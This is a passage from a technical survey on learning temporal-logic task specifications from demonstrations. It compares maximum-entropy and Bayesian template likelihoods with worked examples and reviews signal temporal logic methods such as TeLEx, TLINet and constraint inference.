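Both methods tolerate mislabeled traces but assume that the traces themselves are accurate. The 2026 method of Fahim and colleagues, which is not Bayesian, allows errors in the traces, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. An 11-step trace over 15 propositions, the average size in Kim's air-combat data, has 166 versions with at most one error and 13,696 with at most two.

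Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, kept the template and repeatedly updated the posterior using demonstrations and a teacher's judgments of the robot's own attempts. In a user study on laying a table, the inferred task's average similarity to the true task was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92).

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper and colleagues (2024) use Bayesian inference to learn a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards, from state-action traces. They search by simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts fewer moves to worse solutions over time. They tested the method on gridworlds against one that can learn only rewards of 0 and 1. According to *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026), Topper and colleagues' method has no guarantee that behaviour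 determines the machine, or that the posterior concentrates on the right one as data accumulate.

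## The two kinds of score on one example

The 2018 maximum-entropy likelihood and the two template likelihoods all use only whether a demonstration satisfies the formula, so a small example with made-up numbers is enough to compare them. Formula A is "reach yellow" and formula B is "reach yellow and avoid red". An agent that moves at random satisfies A in 20% of attempts and B in 5%, so q is 0.2 for A and 0.05 for B. A has one clause, B has two, and the template allows no others. A and B have equal prior probability, so the ratio of their likelihoods is their posterior odds.

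### Five successful demonstrations

Suppose five demonstrations all reach yellow and avoid red. Under maximum entropy, each is p/q times as probable as under random actions, and the learner estimates p as 1 for both formulas. The complexity-based likelihood doubles a demonstration's weight for every clause. The complexity-independent likelihood gives 1 − ε to any demonstration that satisfies the formula.

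| Likelihood | A | B | Odds for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | (1/0.2)⁵ = 3,125 | (1/0.05)⁵ = 3,200,000 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Complexity-based | (2¹)⁵ = 32 | (2²)⁵ = 1,024 | 32 to 1 |
| Complexity-independent | (1 − ε)⁵ | (1 − ε)⁵ | 1 to 1 |

If the agent wanted only to reach yellow, then under the maximum-entropy model a quarter of its successes (0.05/0.2) would avoid red by luck. Five in a row would do so once in 4⁵ = 1,024 times, which gives the odds of 1,024 to 1. The calculation is the same under the complexity-based likelihood, except that luck would keep the agent off red half the time, so the odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1.

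A demonstrator chooses what to do with the task in mind, so the coincidence that all five traces avoid red should count as evidence. The complexity-independent likelihood ignores it, so the choice between formulas depends only on the prior. Ignoring it would be right if the traces had come about in some other way and a judge had only accepted them, because five accepted traces that avoid red are no evidence that the judge would have rejected one that touched it.

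When every demonstration succeeds, the maximum-entropy likelihood of N demonstrations is proportional to (1/q)ᴺ, and the complexity-based likelihood of a formula with n clauses is (2ⁿ)ᴺ. Both apply the size principle, and the complexity-based score is the maximum-entropy score with q replaced by 2⁻ⁿ. In the example, this changes q from 0.2 to 0.5 for the one-clause formula and from 0.05 to 0.25 for the two-clause formula.

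This replacement can make the odds too high or too low. On a map with no red tiles, A and B have the same q, so maximum entropy gives even odds however many demonstrations there are, but the complexity-based likelihood still gives 32 to 1 for avoiding red. If the only way to yellow were a narrow path through lava, so that q for B was 0.002, the maximum-entropy odds would be ten billion to one, but the complexity-based odds would still be 32 to 1.

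### One demonstration touches red

Now suppose that one of the five demonstrations touches red on its way to yellow. All five satisfy A, but only four satisfy B. The maximum-entropy learner estimates p as 1 for A and 0.8 for B, which gives

- A: (1/0.2)⁵ = 3,125;
- B: (0.8/0.05)⁴ × (0.2/0.95) = 65,536 × 0.2105 = 13,797.

The odds are still 4.4 to 1 for B.

The penalty that Shah and colleagues intended is 4 ln 2 for each clause in the template, or 8 ln 2 here, which gives a violating demonstration a weight of 2⁻⁸, or 1/256:

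- A: 2⁵ = 32;
- B: 4⁴ × 1/256 = 1.

The odds are now 32 to 1 for A.

The two learners disagree mainly because maximum entropy fits the demonstrator's competence to the data, while the template method fixes the penalty for a violation in advance. Under B, a satisfying demonstration has a template weight of 4 and a violating one a weight of 0.0039. Maximum entropy with q = 0.25 and p fixed at 0.997 gives almost the same weights, 3.99 and 0.0040. The template method therefore in effect assumes that the demonstrator fails about three times in a thousand, so one failure in five attempts is strong evidence that avoiding red was not part of the task.

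Applying maximum entropy with each combination of assumptions separates the effect of p from the effect of q.

| | p fitted to the data | p fixed at 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| q from the dynamics (0.2 and 0.05) | 4.4 to 1 for B | 6.2 to 1 for A |
| q guessed from the clauses (0.5 and 0.25) | 1.1 to 1 for A | 31 to 1 for A |

Fixing p shifts the odds towards A by a factor of about 27, whereas guessing q shifts them by a factor of about 5.

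A larger template implies an even more reliable demonstrator. The dinner-table template has room for 37 clauses, so the intended penalty is 148 ln 2, which corresponds to fewer than one failure in 10⁴⁴ attempts. That figure comes entirely from the number of clauses the designer allowed, not from anything known about the people laying the table.

With a fitted p, the effect of a failure on B's likelihood depends on the other demonstrations. Among 20 demonstrations, the first to touch red divides the likelihood by about 1,000, the second by about 240 and the third by about 130, because each failure makes the next less surprising. In the template method, every failure divides it by 1,024. The template odds favour B only if fewer than 10% of demonstrations touch red, while the maximum-entropy odds favour B until about 27% do.

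More data therefore doesn't settle the disagreement if the true rate lies between these limits. With 3 failures in 20, the maximum-entropy odds are about 34,000 to 1 for B, and the template odds are 1,024 to 1 for A. Maximum entropy gives the more sensible answer here, since an agent that didn't care about red would touch it in three out of four successes, and this agent touched it in only three out of twenty. The template method assumes that every demonstration is acceptable, and when that is true, a violation does show that a formula is wrong.

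Fitting p has its own weakness, because it allows every formula its own excuse. Suppose that two of the five demonstrations reach yellow through a northern corridor, which a random agent does once in a thousand attempts. "Reach yellow through the corridor" then has p = 0.4 and a likelihood of

(0.4/0.001)² × (0.6/0.999)³ = 160,000 × 0.217 = 34,700,

about 11 times that of A, although three of the five demonstrations violate it. If the learner fixes p at 0.9 for every formula, A is 2.3 times as probable as the corridor formula, and B is still 6 times as probable as A.

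A fixed, moderate competence is thus a reasonable choice when there are few demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made a similar choice in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, where they had only one or two demonstrations and fixed the rationality coefficient λ at 10. They report nearly identical results when they instead chose λ to bring the competence as close as possible to 4/5.

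### Assumptions, cost and output

| | Maximum entropy (2018) | Template, complexity-based |
|---|---|---|
| Needed besides the demonstrations | Propositions, candidate formulas, dynamics | Propositions, candidate clauses |
| Main computation | q for each formula it scores | Checking sampled formulas against every demonstration |
| A failed demonstration | Price depends on the fitted p | Fixed price |
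| Prior | Equal for all formulas that the demonstrator satisfies at least as often as chance | Each condition and subtask included with probability 0.8, plus a program for orders |
| Output | One best formula | A posterior over formulas |

If nobody knows the dynamics, only the template method can be used. Where both would work, the published running times don't show which is faster, because they come from different problems. Computing q takes longer in a bigger world or for a formula that needs more memory, but q doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so extra ones add almost no computation. The template sampler is unaffected by the size of the world, but it slows down as demonstrations become longer or more numerous.

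The prior matters to both methods. Suppose each extra bit in a formula's description halves its prior probability. With five clean demonstrations, the maximum-entropy odds for B would outweigh the penalty for a red-avoidance clause of up to nine bits, and the complexity-based odds would outweigh the penalty for one of up to four bits. After one failure, the maximum-entropy odds of 4.4 to 1 would outweigh only two bits, the number needed just to name one of four colours. The 0.8 prior, by contrast, favours B. It would raise the maximum-entropy odds for B to about 18 to 1 and cut the template odds for A from 32 to 1 to 8 to 1.

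A posterior is useful for judging a new trace. With equal priors and one failure in five, the maximum-entropy odds give A a probability of 18%, so a new trace that touches red and reaches yellow has an 18% chance of being acceptable. A learner that returns only the best formula would reject the trace without reporting any uncertainty. The 2018 search works this way. It is fast because it never computes q for 758 of the 930 candidates, so it has no scores for them to include in a posterior. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues list efficient averaging over the whole class as future work. At 0.4 seconds per value of q, scoring all 930 candidates would have taken about six minutes, so computing time is an obstacle only for much larger classes.

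### Combining the two

"Maximum entropy" refers to a likelihood, and "Bayesian" means combining a likelihood with a prior, so the names of the methods don't explain the differences in the table. The same distinction applies to inferring rewards, where researchers have used each likelihood to compute both a single estimate and a full posterior.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* already combines the two. It takes the posterior probability of a task to be proportional to

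exp(−size − θ × surprise),

where size is the length of the task's description in bits, and surprise is that of the demonstrations under the causal-entropy model. The weight θ was 1 in the experiments, so each extra bit divides the probability by e. On that scale, B's gain of ln 1,024 = 6.9 from five clean demonstrations would pay for six extra bits.

A Bayesian learner can treat the competence p as unknown too, and average over its possible values. If every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely in advance, p⁵ averages 1/6 and p⁴(1 − p) averages 1/30. With one failure in five, the likelihoods become 3,125/6 = 521 for A and 20⁴/(0.95 × 30) = 5,614 for B, or odds of 10.8 to 1 for B. However, the odds for the corridor formula over A are then 32 to 1, higher than with a fitted p, because this prior makes a demonstrator who usually fails as likely as one who usually succeeds. A prior concentrated on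 high competence would avoid this.

In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) borrow from both methods without computing a posterior. They infer rules about how people arrange objects in a box, such as "every red object is west of every blue one". They use a template to list candidate rules, as the Bayesian method does, and keep those that every demonstration satisfies. Then they estimate how often each rule would be satisfied by chance, an idea they take from the 2018 maximum-entropy work. They do this without a model of the dynamics, by copying a demonstration and moving each object to a random place, 100 times. A rule stays in the specification if the probability that all the demonstrations would satisfy it by accident is below 5%.

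Cuellar and colleagues tested this with 35 participants, who each saw eight arrangements built from 12 rules and then made eight of their own in the same style. The program recovered each rule from the demonstrations of at least 74% of participants. When participants wrote formulas themselves, no rule appeared correctly in more than 86% of the formulas, and most appeared in 20% or fewer. For 15 participants, the researchers replaced the random arrangements with 100 that other people had made without instructions. Both groups gave similar ratings for how well the inferred rules matched their own arrangements, so random placement may be an adequate substitute for a person with no particular rule in mind. The groups were small, though, and arranging boxes of coloured objects leaves little room for habit.

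The 5% test has two weaknesses as a substitute for a posterior. It applies to each rule separately, so if a template offers 100 unrelated rules that each have nearly a 5% chance of fitting by chance, about five will pass. It also applies only to rules that every demonstration satisfies. In the example with one failure, the learner would drop "avoid red" without weighing the other four demonstrations.

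A full combination would put the maximum-entropy likelihood inside the template method's sampler. The sampler draws 10,000 formulas, so computing q for each one at 0.4 seconds would add about 67 minutes, or less if the program stored the values for formulas it had already visited. The added time is within the 10 to 90 minutes the template method already takes, at least for a world as small as the 2018 grid.

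## Signal temporal logic and the learning of thresholds

The template method needs its propositions defined in advance. Before it could learn that wrists must stay away from the centrepiece, somebody had to decide how many centimetres counted as too close. Signal temporal logic (STL) includes such thresholds in the formula, so a learner can fit them to data.

### Robustness

An STL formula describes a *signal*, a record of real-valued measurements such as speed or position. Its basic statements are *predicates*, which compare a measurement with a number, such as "speed below 5". Its temporal operators have time intervals, counted from the moment of evaluation. For example, always[0,3] means at every moment from now until three steps later, and eventually[2,6] means at some moment between two and six steps from now. Tumova and colleagues point out a drawback of this extra precision: because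 STL works with continuous signals, questions that a program can always answer about a linear temporal logic formula are generally undecidable for an STL formula.

Every formula also has a *robustness*, a number that is positive when the signal satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The definition is recursive:

- the robustness of "speed below 5" at one moment is 5 minus the speed;
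- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two robustness values, and "or" the larger;
- *always* takes the smallest value in its interval, and *eventually* the largest;
- for a *until* b, each moment in the interval gets the smaller of b's value there and a's lowest value before it, and the formula takes the largest of these results.

Take a car whose speed at four successive steps is 3.0, 4.2, 4.8 and 4.5.

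| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Whole signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | |
| 5 − speed | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | always below 5: 0.2 |
| speed − 4.7 | −1.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | eventually above 4.7: 0.1 |
| 4.5 − speed | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | always below 4.5: −0.3 |

"Always below 5" has robustness 0.2 because the fastest sample, 4.8, is 0.2 under the limit. "Always below 5, and eventually above 4.7" has robustness 0.1, the smaller of the values for its two parts, 0.2 and 0.1. "Below 4.5 until above 4.7" also has robustness 0.1, because the car first exceeds 4.7 at step 2, by 0.1, and before that it was at least 0.3 under 4.5.

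According to *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* (2017), a formula with robustness 0.2 stays true if every measured margin shifts by less than 0.2. A sensor error of up to 0.1 can't change whether "always below 5" holds, but an error of 0.3 at step 2 could. Robustness depends on the units, though. For a formula that combines a speed limit with a minimum distance, it is the smaller of a margin in metres per second and a margin in metres, so measuring the distance in centimetres instead can change which part determines the result.

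### Unknown thresholds

A *parametric* formula leaves some of its numbers unknown, such as the threshold α and the time limit b in "always[0,b] speed at most α". Raising α can only turn the formula from false to true, and raising b can only turn it from true to false. This *monotonicity* lets a program avoid trying every value. If b is fixed, α lies between 0 and 20, and two decimal places are enough, there are about 2,000 candidates for α, but bisection needs only 11 tests to find the lowest one that makes the formula true of the signal.

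With two unknowns, the result is a boundary instead of a single value. For the car's speeds, the lowest α that works depends on b:

| Time limit b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible α | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Labelled failures narrow the choice. If a failed run reached 6.1, then for b = 3 any limit from 4.8 up to 6.1 separates it from the successful one. *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) applies the same idea to a labelled dataset. Its algorithm finds good parameter values quickly by using the fact that loosening a threshold never reduces the number of successes the formula accepts.

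From successful examples alone, a learner can set the threshold arbitrarily high. A limit of 1,000 fits the car's speeds. Maximizing robustness makes the problem worse, because robustness equals α − 4.8 and is therefore higher for a limit of 1,000 than for 5. The learner needs a criterion that rewards a close fit.

### Tightness in TeLEx

In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017) fit the unknown numbers in a given template using only successful traces. They considered minimising the absolute value of robustness, but this has a corner at zero, where the optimum lies, which causes trouble for gradient-based methods. A limit of 4.79 would also score almost as well as 4.8, although the car broke the 4.79 limit.

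Their *tightness metric* starts from the margin r of each predicate at each moment, here α minus the speed, and passes it through a "peak function":

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r).

This function is negative when r is negative and zero at r = 0. As r increases from zero, the function rises steeply to a peak, then falls slowly back towards zero. A larger β moves the peak closer to r = 0. With β = 20, the peak is at r = 0.15 and has a height of 4.1.

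The metric then combines these values much as robustness does, taking the smallest for "and" and *always* and the largest for "or" and *eventually*. Finally, it multiplies the result for each temporal operator by a factor that grows with the length of the interval for *always* and shrinks with it for *eventually*. This steers the learner toward rules that hold for longer and events that happen sooner.

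The next table applies this to "always[0,3] speed at most α" on the same four speeds, with β = 20. It omits the interval's factor, which is the same in every row because the interval is fixed.

| α | Robustness | P at the 3.0 sample | P at the 4.8 sample | Score (lowest of the four samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.70 | −0.10 | 0.41 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| 4.80 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.82 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
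| 5.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 3.76 | 0.36 |
| 6.00 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 95.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best limit is about 4.82, lower than the 4.95 that would put the fastest sample at the peak. The metric applies the peak function to each sample before taking the minimum over time, so once the fastest sample is safely inside the limit, the slowest one, which is far below any possible limit, determines the score.

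Oddly, this means that when b is also unknown and β = 20, no setting of the interval factor makes the metric choose the rule that covers the whole drive over the one that covers its first two samples. The best limit over the first two samples is 4.22, which scores 0.52, compared with 0.39 for all four. The interval factor can favour the longer interval by at most 1.21 to 1, too little to close the gap.

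For several traces, TeLEx maximises the lowest score. Jha and colleagues prove that the metric is nonnegative exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. Because the metric is smooth, a standard optimiser can use its gradient. In 2017 they tested this on a known curve, with templates of 2 to 24 unknown bounds. The learned bounds had robustness between 0.02 and 0.12. The gradient-based version ran 30 to 100 times as fast as a gradient-free version, which failed to finish within an hour for more than 18 unknowns. They also ran TeLEx on 221 seconds of recorded driving from a public dataset. Given the template "whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction, speed is at most α", it returned α = 22.01 in under nine seconds.

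The guarantee applies only if the optimiser ends at a nonnegative score. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) ran TeLEx on 20 trajectories that pass an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side. One template described the motion with two boxes and left the time of switching between them unknown. None of the 20 trajectories satisfied the resulting formula, so the optimiser had presumably stopped at a negative score.

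A tightly fitted limit also tends to be too strict for the next run. If a driver's runs are independent and the driver's habits don't change, each of six runs is equally likely to be the fastest. So a limit fitted exactly to the first five rejects the sixth one time in six, even though that run may be just as good.

### Finding the structure of the formula

TeLEx needs a person to write the template. Other methods search for it, nearly all of them using traces with labels.

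A *decision tree* asks one simple question at a time, such as "did the speed stay below 4 during the first ten steps?". At each branch, the program picks the question, with its thresholds and times, that best separates the successes from the failures, then repeats the process on each side. Joining the answers along each successful path with "and", then joining those paths with "or", gives a formula. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) object in *TLINet* that such trees don't scale well as the dataset or the tree grows.

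A *grid search* tries only a short list of values for each unknown. Even so, a template with three thresholds and two time limits has 100,000 versions if each has ten possible values, and the program must repeat the search for every template. The 2019 method for past-time formulas limits this work by keeping the templates small. It optimises each one separately, then joins the results with "or", evaluating the combined formula as it grows.

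*Genetic search* treats formulas as trees of operators. It keeps a population of them, swaps branches between the better ones, makes random changes and repeats. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) uses genetic search to learn constraints from demonstrations, and fits each candidate's thresholds by simulated annealing.

Neural networks can replace the search for a formula with ordinary training. TLINet uses a different kind of module for each part of a formula. A predicate module learns which measurements to compare with which threshold. A temporal module learns the start and end of a time interval and whether to use *always* or *eventually*. A Boolean module learns which parts to include and whether to join them with "and" or "or". Training adjusts all the modules together, with a penalty for each part included, and a program then reads the formula from the learned settings. TLINet can nest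 one temporal operator inside another, but it does not support *until*.

Robustness is awkward to train on because a maximum depends on only one sample, so the other samples provide no training signal. The usual remedy is a weighted average that favours larger values, but it can get the sign wrong. For "eventually above 4.7" on the car's speeds, the true robustness is 0.1, but a standard weighting (softmax with a scale of 1) gives −0.25, which would mark a satisfied formula as violated. TLINet first divides the values by the size of the largest, which gives the small ones almost no weight, and gets 0.08. Li and colleagues prove that with suitable settings the sign is always right.

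Even a good search may not find a unique formula. In *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, Fronda and Abbas (2022) compared several inference methods and observed that different formulas can reach similar error rates on the same data.

### Accurate formulas that the data don't satisfy

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a network like TLINet with TeLEx's peak function. The data fall into several classes, such as different manipulation tasks, and the network learns one formula per class. A trace should satisfy the formula of its own class and violate the others.

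To classify a new trace, the program adds up, for each class, the amounts by which the formulas' robustness values are on the wrong side of zero for that class, and picks the class with the smallest total. Suppose a trace has robustness −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 for the formulas of three classes. The totals are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, so the program picks the first class, although the trace satisfies none of the formulas. A classifier can therefore be accurate even when its formulas describe the data incorrectly.

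Training has two stages. The first searches for formulas that separate the classes. The second keeps their structure and time intervals and adjusts only the thresholds, so that traces satisfy the formula of their own class by a small margin. With signals scaled from 0 to 1 and β = 20, the target margin is 0.15. Penalties discourage violations of formulas that should hold, weaker separation between the classes, and large changes to the thresholds.

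The three datasets are 2,000 vessel tracks in three classes, 17,500 synthetic trajectories in seven classes, and 3,620 movements of a simulated robot hand in twelve tasks from the CALVIN benchmark. The table gives results on held-out traces.

| Data | Stage | Correct class | Own formula satisfied | All formulas as required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | first | 98.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |
| Vessels | second | 96.0% | 87.3% | 79.7% |
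| Synthetic | first | 99.6% | 96.6% | 72.2% |
| Synthetic | second | 99.5% | 94.4% | 69.5% |
| Robot hand | first | 90.1% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Robot hand | second | 89.5% | 70.8% | 56.8% |

For one robot task, rotating an object, no test trace satisfied the learned formula because the formula's height limit was slightly beyond the recorded range. The program still classified 71% of these traces correctly.

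Tightening worked mainly on the vessel data. Among formulas that the traces satisfied both before and after the second stage, the upper quartile of robustness fell from 0.31 to 0.16, close to the target. However, more traces violated the formula of their own class, and weakening the penalty for violations lowered the share that satisfied it to 75.7%. On the other two datasets, the rule for choosing a final model stopped the process almost at once, so the thresholds hardly moved.

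The learned formulas are short. For vessels that pass an island on their way to harbour, the formula requires x below 55.1 at steps 5 and 6 and y above 26.6 from step 43 to step 45. This distinguishes them from the other two classes, but a reader would not guess from the formula that the vessels were heading for a harbour.

Wang and colleagues also report a set of classes for each trace, meant to contain the true class at least 90% of the time. They use conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off from held-out examples. With a single cut-off for all classes, the sets for traces from one synthetic class contained that class only 46% of the time. Separate cut-offs for each class raised this to 87%. The guarantee applies only to the label, and a formula can give a trace the right label even if the trace violates the formula.

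Labels can also lead a learner to infer only part of a task. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on 2,000 labelled trajectories of a simulated robot that had to put block A in a basket and then block B. The learned formula misclassified 2.2% of test trajectories, compared with 5.4% for TLINet without their training method. It requires block A to stay inside a box from step 24 to step 38 and has no condition on block B. Li and colleagues call this a simplified yet sufficient specification, which is fair for classifying these trajectories, but a robot following the formula could leave block B on the table.

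### Ranking demonstrations by robustness

A separate line of work starts with the formulas and uses robustness to learn a reward. Aniruddh Puranic, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Stefanos Nikolaidis introduced it in 2020, in *Learning from Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic*. A person writes the task requirements as formulas, and the program scores each demonstration by its robustness and ranks them. The ranking determines how much each demonstration contributes to the reward. Imperfect demonstrations can then be useful, because the program can use the formulas to identify the poor ones.

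The ranking depends on how the program combines several formulas. Suppose the task is to keep the speed below 5 and to get within one metre of a charger, and three demonstrations have these robustness values:

| Demonstration | Speed limit | Near the charger | Smaller value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Ranking the demonstrations by the smaller value gives the order A, B, C. Ranking them by the sum gives B, C, A, which places a demonstration that broke the speed limit above one that met both requirements. The sum also adds metres per second to metres. Someone therefore has to choose weights and decide which rules a demonstration may never break, and these choices partly determine the reward.

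Puranic and colleagues tested their method on grid worlds and simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, and reported that it outperformed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because the formulas gave it information about the task that the other method had to infer. A 2021 follow-up extended the approach to stochastic environments with continuous states.

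More recent work can build a reward from an STL formula without demonstrations. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) picks a specific time for each "eventually" in the formula, which turns the task into a timed list of subgoals. It then rewards the agent for each subgoal it achieves instead of only at the end. A learned estimate of future reward guides the choice of times. Across five simulated environments, including one with a four-legged robot, success rates improved by an average of 31.6% over the best competing method. *TGPO* doesn't cover formulas that contain "or" or that require something to keep happening.

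### Behaviour without an agent

Most methods for learning STL formulas do not model how an agent with a given task would behave. They can compute whether a trace satisfies a formula, and by how much, but not how probable the trace would be if the agent were trying to satisfy that formula.

In one of TeLEx's own tests, Jha and colleagues simulated two guards on a ten-by-ten grid, each of which always heads for the nearest intruder. From 1,000 steps, TeLEx learned that the guards stay at least 4.998 apart. The formula accurately describes the recording, but neither guard was trying to keep its distance. The gap is a by-product of how they choose targets and of there never being more than two intruders.

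A model of the agent would also change how a learner treats thresholds. Suppose the highest speed reached in five successful drives is 4.8, and the top speed of a random drive is uniformly distributed between 4 and 8. Random driving then satisfies "always at most 4.8" 20% of the time and "always at most 5" 25% of the time. By the size principle, the five drives are (0.25/0.2)⁵, or about 3, times as likely under the 4.8 threshold as under 5. But if 5 takes two fewer bits to write down and each bit halves the prior probability, 5 has 4 times the prior probability of 4.8, so the learner should slightly prefer 5. TeLEx would return a number just above 4.8, with no indication that 5 was about as plausible.

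Such rates are hard to calculate for a real car because its dynamics are continuous. ILCL instead trains simulated agents to maximise a known reward and looks for a constraint that the agents violate but the demonstrations satisfy.

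## Rules inferred from shortcuts not taken

When a demonstrator takes a longer route than necessary, one possible explanation is a rule against the shorter one. The detour to the drying tile was an example. To use such evidence, a learner must estimate what the demonstrator would have done without the rule. It can base the estimate on an agent that moves at random, or on one that pursues the demonstrator's known goal as efficiently as it can.

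### Fewer violations than a random agent

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for formulas that the demonstrator breaks much less than a random agent would. They measure how badly a trace breaks a formula by its *violation cost*, the smallest number of steps to delete so that the rest satisfies the formula. A discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. For example, the trace plain, blue, yellow breaks the drying rule, and deleting either the blue or the yellow step would fix it. With γ = 0.9, the blue step has weight 0.9 and the yellow step 0.81, so the violation cost is 0.81.

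A formula's score is the demonstrator's cost minus the random agent's cost, and lower is better. Both agents have zero cost under the formula "true", so it scores zero.

To find the random agent's cost, a program runs the formula's automaton alongside the dynamics. It forms every pair of a world state s and a memory state q. Each time the agent reaches a new tile, the program either lets the automaton read the tile or skips it, which costs 1 and leaves the memory state unchanged. The expected cost from a pair is

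V(s, q) = average of min{γV(s′, q′), 1 + γV(s′, q)},

where the average runs over the random actions and their results s′, and q′ is the memory state after reading s′. Pairs from which the automaton can never accept keep the largest possible cost, 1/(1 − γ). Otherwise the program would never skip anything and every cost would be zero.

The program repeats this update until the values settle. One round takes time proportional to |S|²|Q||U|, the number of world states squared times the numbers of memory states and actions. For the drying rule on an eight-by-eight grid, that is 64² × 3 × 4 = 49,152 steps. The number of world states is squared because the program considers moves from any tile to any other. If it stored only the possible moves, with two results for each action, it would need 1,536 steps. Testing many candidate formulas adds even more computation, because each needs its own automaton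 and its own rounds of updates.

Kasenberg and Scheutz score the demonstrator in two ways. The state-based score uses the states the demonstrator reached, so it counts bad luck as disobedience. The action-based score uses the demonstrator's choices and computes the expected cost of a policy that keeps making them.

In 2017 they tested both scores with a genetic search over formulas that begin with "always", weighing each formula's score against its length. In one world, the agent can try to reach a good state, which works 1% of the time, or not try, which never works. The demonstrator always tried, and reached the good state once in three ten-step traces. With the state-based score, 18 of 20 runs settled on "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy, and only two found the true formula, "always good". With the action-based score, all 20 runs found "always good". Vazquez-Chanlatte and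 Seshia later drew the same distinction with probabilities, when they replaced the path distribution with the causal model.

The other test used a vacuuming robot with a small battery. The robot's true formula was "always (vacuum next, until the room is clean)", which no run recovered. "Always eventually clean" is shorter and scored better than the true formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that such simpler formulas describe the robot at least as well, since they lead to the same behaviour. With the action-based score, the search took about nine hours on average, although this world has only 77 states and five actions.

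### Tiles that an efficient agent would have crossed

An observer who knows the demonstrator's goal can make a sharper comparison. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward, such as a small penalty for every step on the way to a goal. The maximum-entropy path model then gives the probability of each path for an agent that has this reward and no rules. Forbidding a tile removes every path that crosses it and spreads their probability over the remaining paths, in proportion to the probability each already had.

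Suppose the agent without rules would cross a certain tile on 60% of its paths, and ten demonstrations all avoid it. Forbidding the tile cuts the total weight Z to 0.4 of its former value, so each remaining path becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable. Over ten demonstrations, the log-likelihood rises by 10 ln 2.5, or about 9.2 nats, which makes the demonstrations about 9,500 times as probable with the rule as without it. If the agent would have crossed the tile on only 5% of its paths, the rule would raise the log-likelihood by just 0.5 nats.

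This is the 2018 score of ln(1/q) per demonstration, but with a goal-seeking agent instead of a random one and the competence p fixed at 1. A single demonstration that crosses the tile therefore rules out the constraint, however many others avoid it. With a fitted p, the constraint would still gain 5.5 nats if nine of ten demonstrations avoided the tile. Scobee and Sastry call this strictness a drawback and propose to relax it in later work.

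If the learner could forbid any set of states and actions, the best-scoring set would contain everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, each forbidding a tile, an action or a feature. In each round, the program picks the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out any demonstration, then recomputes the predictions. After three rounds, the constraints remove at least 70% of the probability that the best possible three would remove.

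The program needs the share of paths that touch a tile at least once. The 2008 forward pass counts visits, so a path that crosses a tile twice counts twice. Scobee and Sastry changed it to track whether a path has already touched each tile.

The search stops when the best new constraint would gain less than 0.1 nats per demonstration, so it forbids only things that more than 9.5% of the predicted paths would include. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. A tile on 20% of the predicted paths has an 80% chance of being absent from one demonstration and an 11% chance of being absent from all of ten demonstrations. The program could forbid the tile in either case, though its absence from one demonstration is much weaker evidence than its absence from ten.

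In 2019, Scobee and Sastry ran the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. It found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden tiles. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent going from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one would almost never make that move anyway. They also learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor there. The method marked enough of the obstacle as forbidden to make the rest of it an unlikely place to walk, but it also forbade three clear squares.

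*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers extended this method to random transitions in 2021 and to continuous dynamics in 2022. The original constraints have no memory, so they cannot express rules about the order of events.

### Bends in a continuous path

In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) learn rules about order from robots' continuous movements. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a quantity such as path length while satisfying a temporal-logic formula. The propositions are regions of space, such as the area around a cup, and the learner has to find the boundaries of these regions as well as the formula that combines them.

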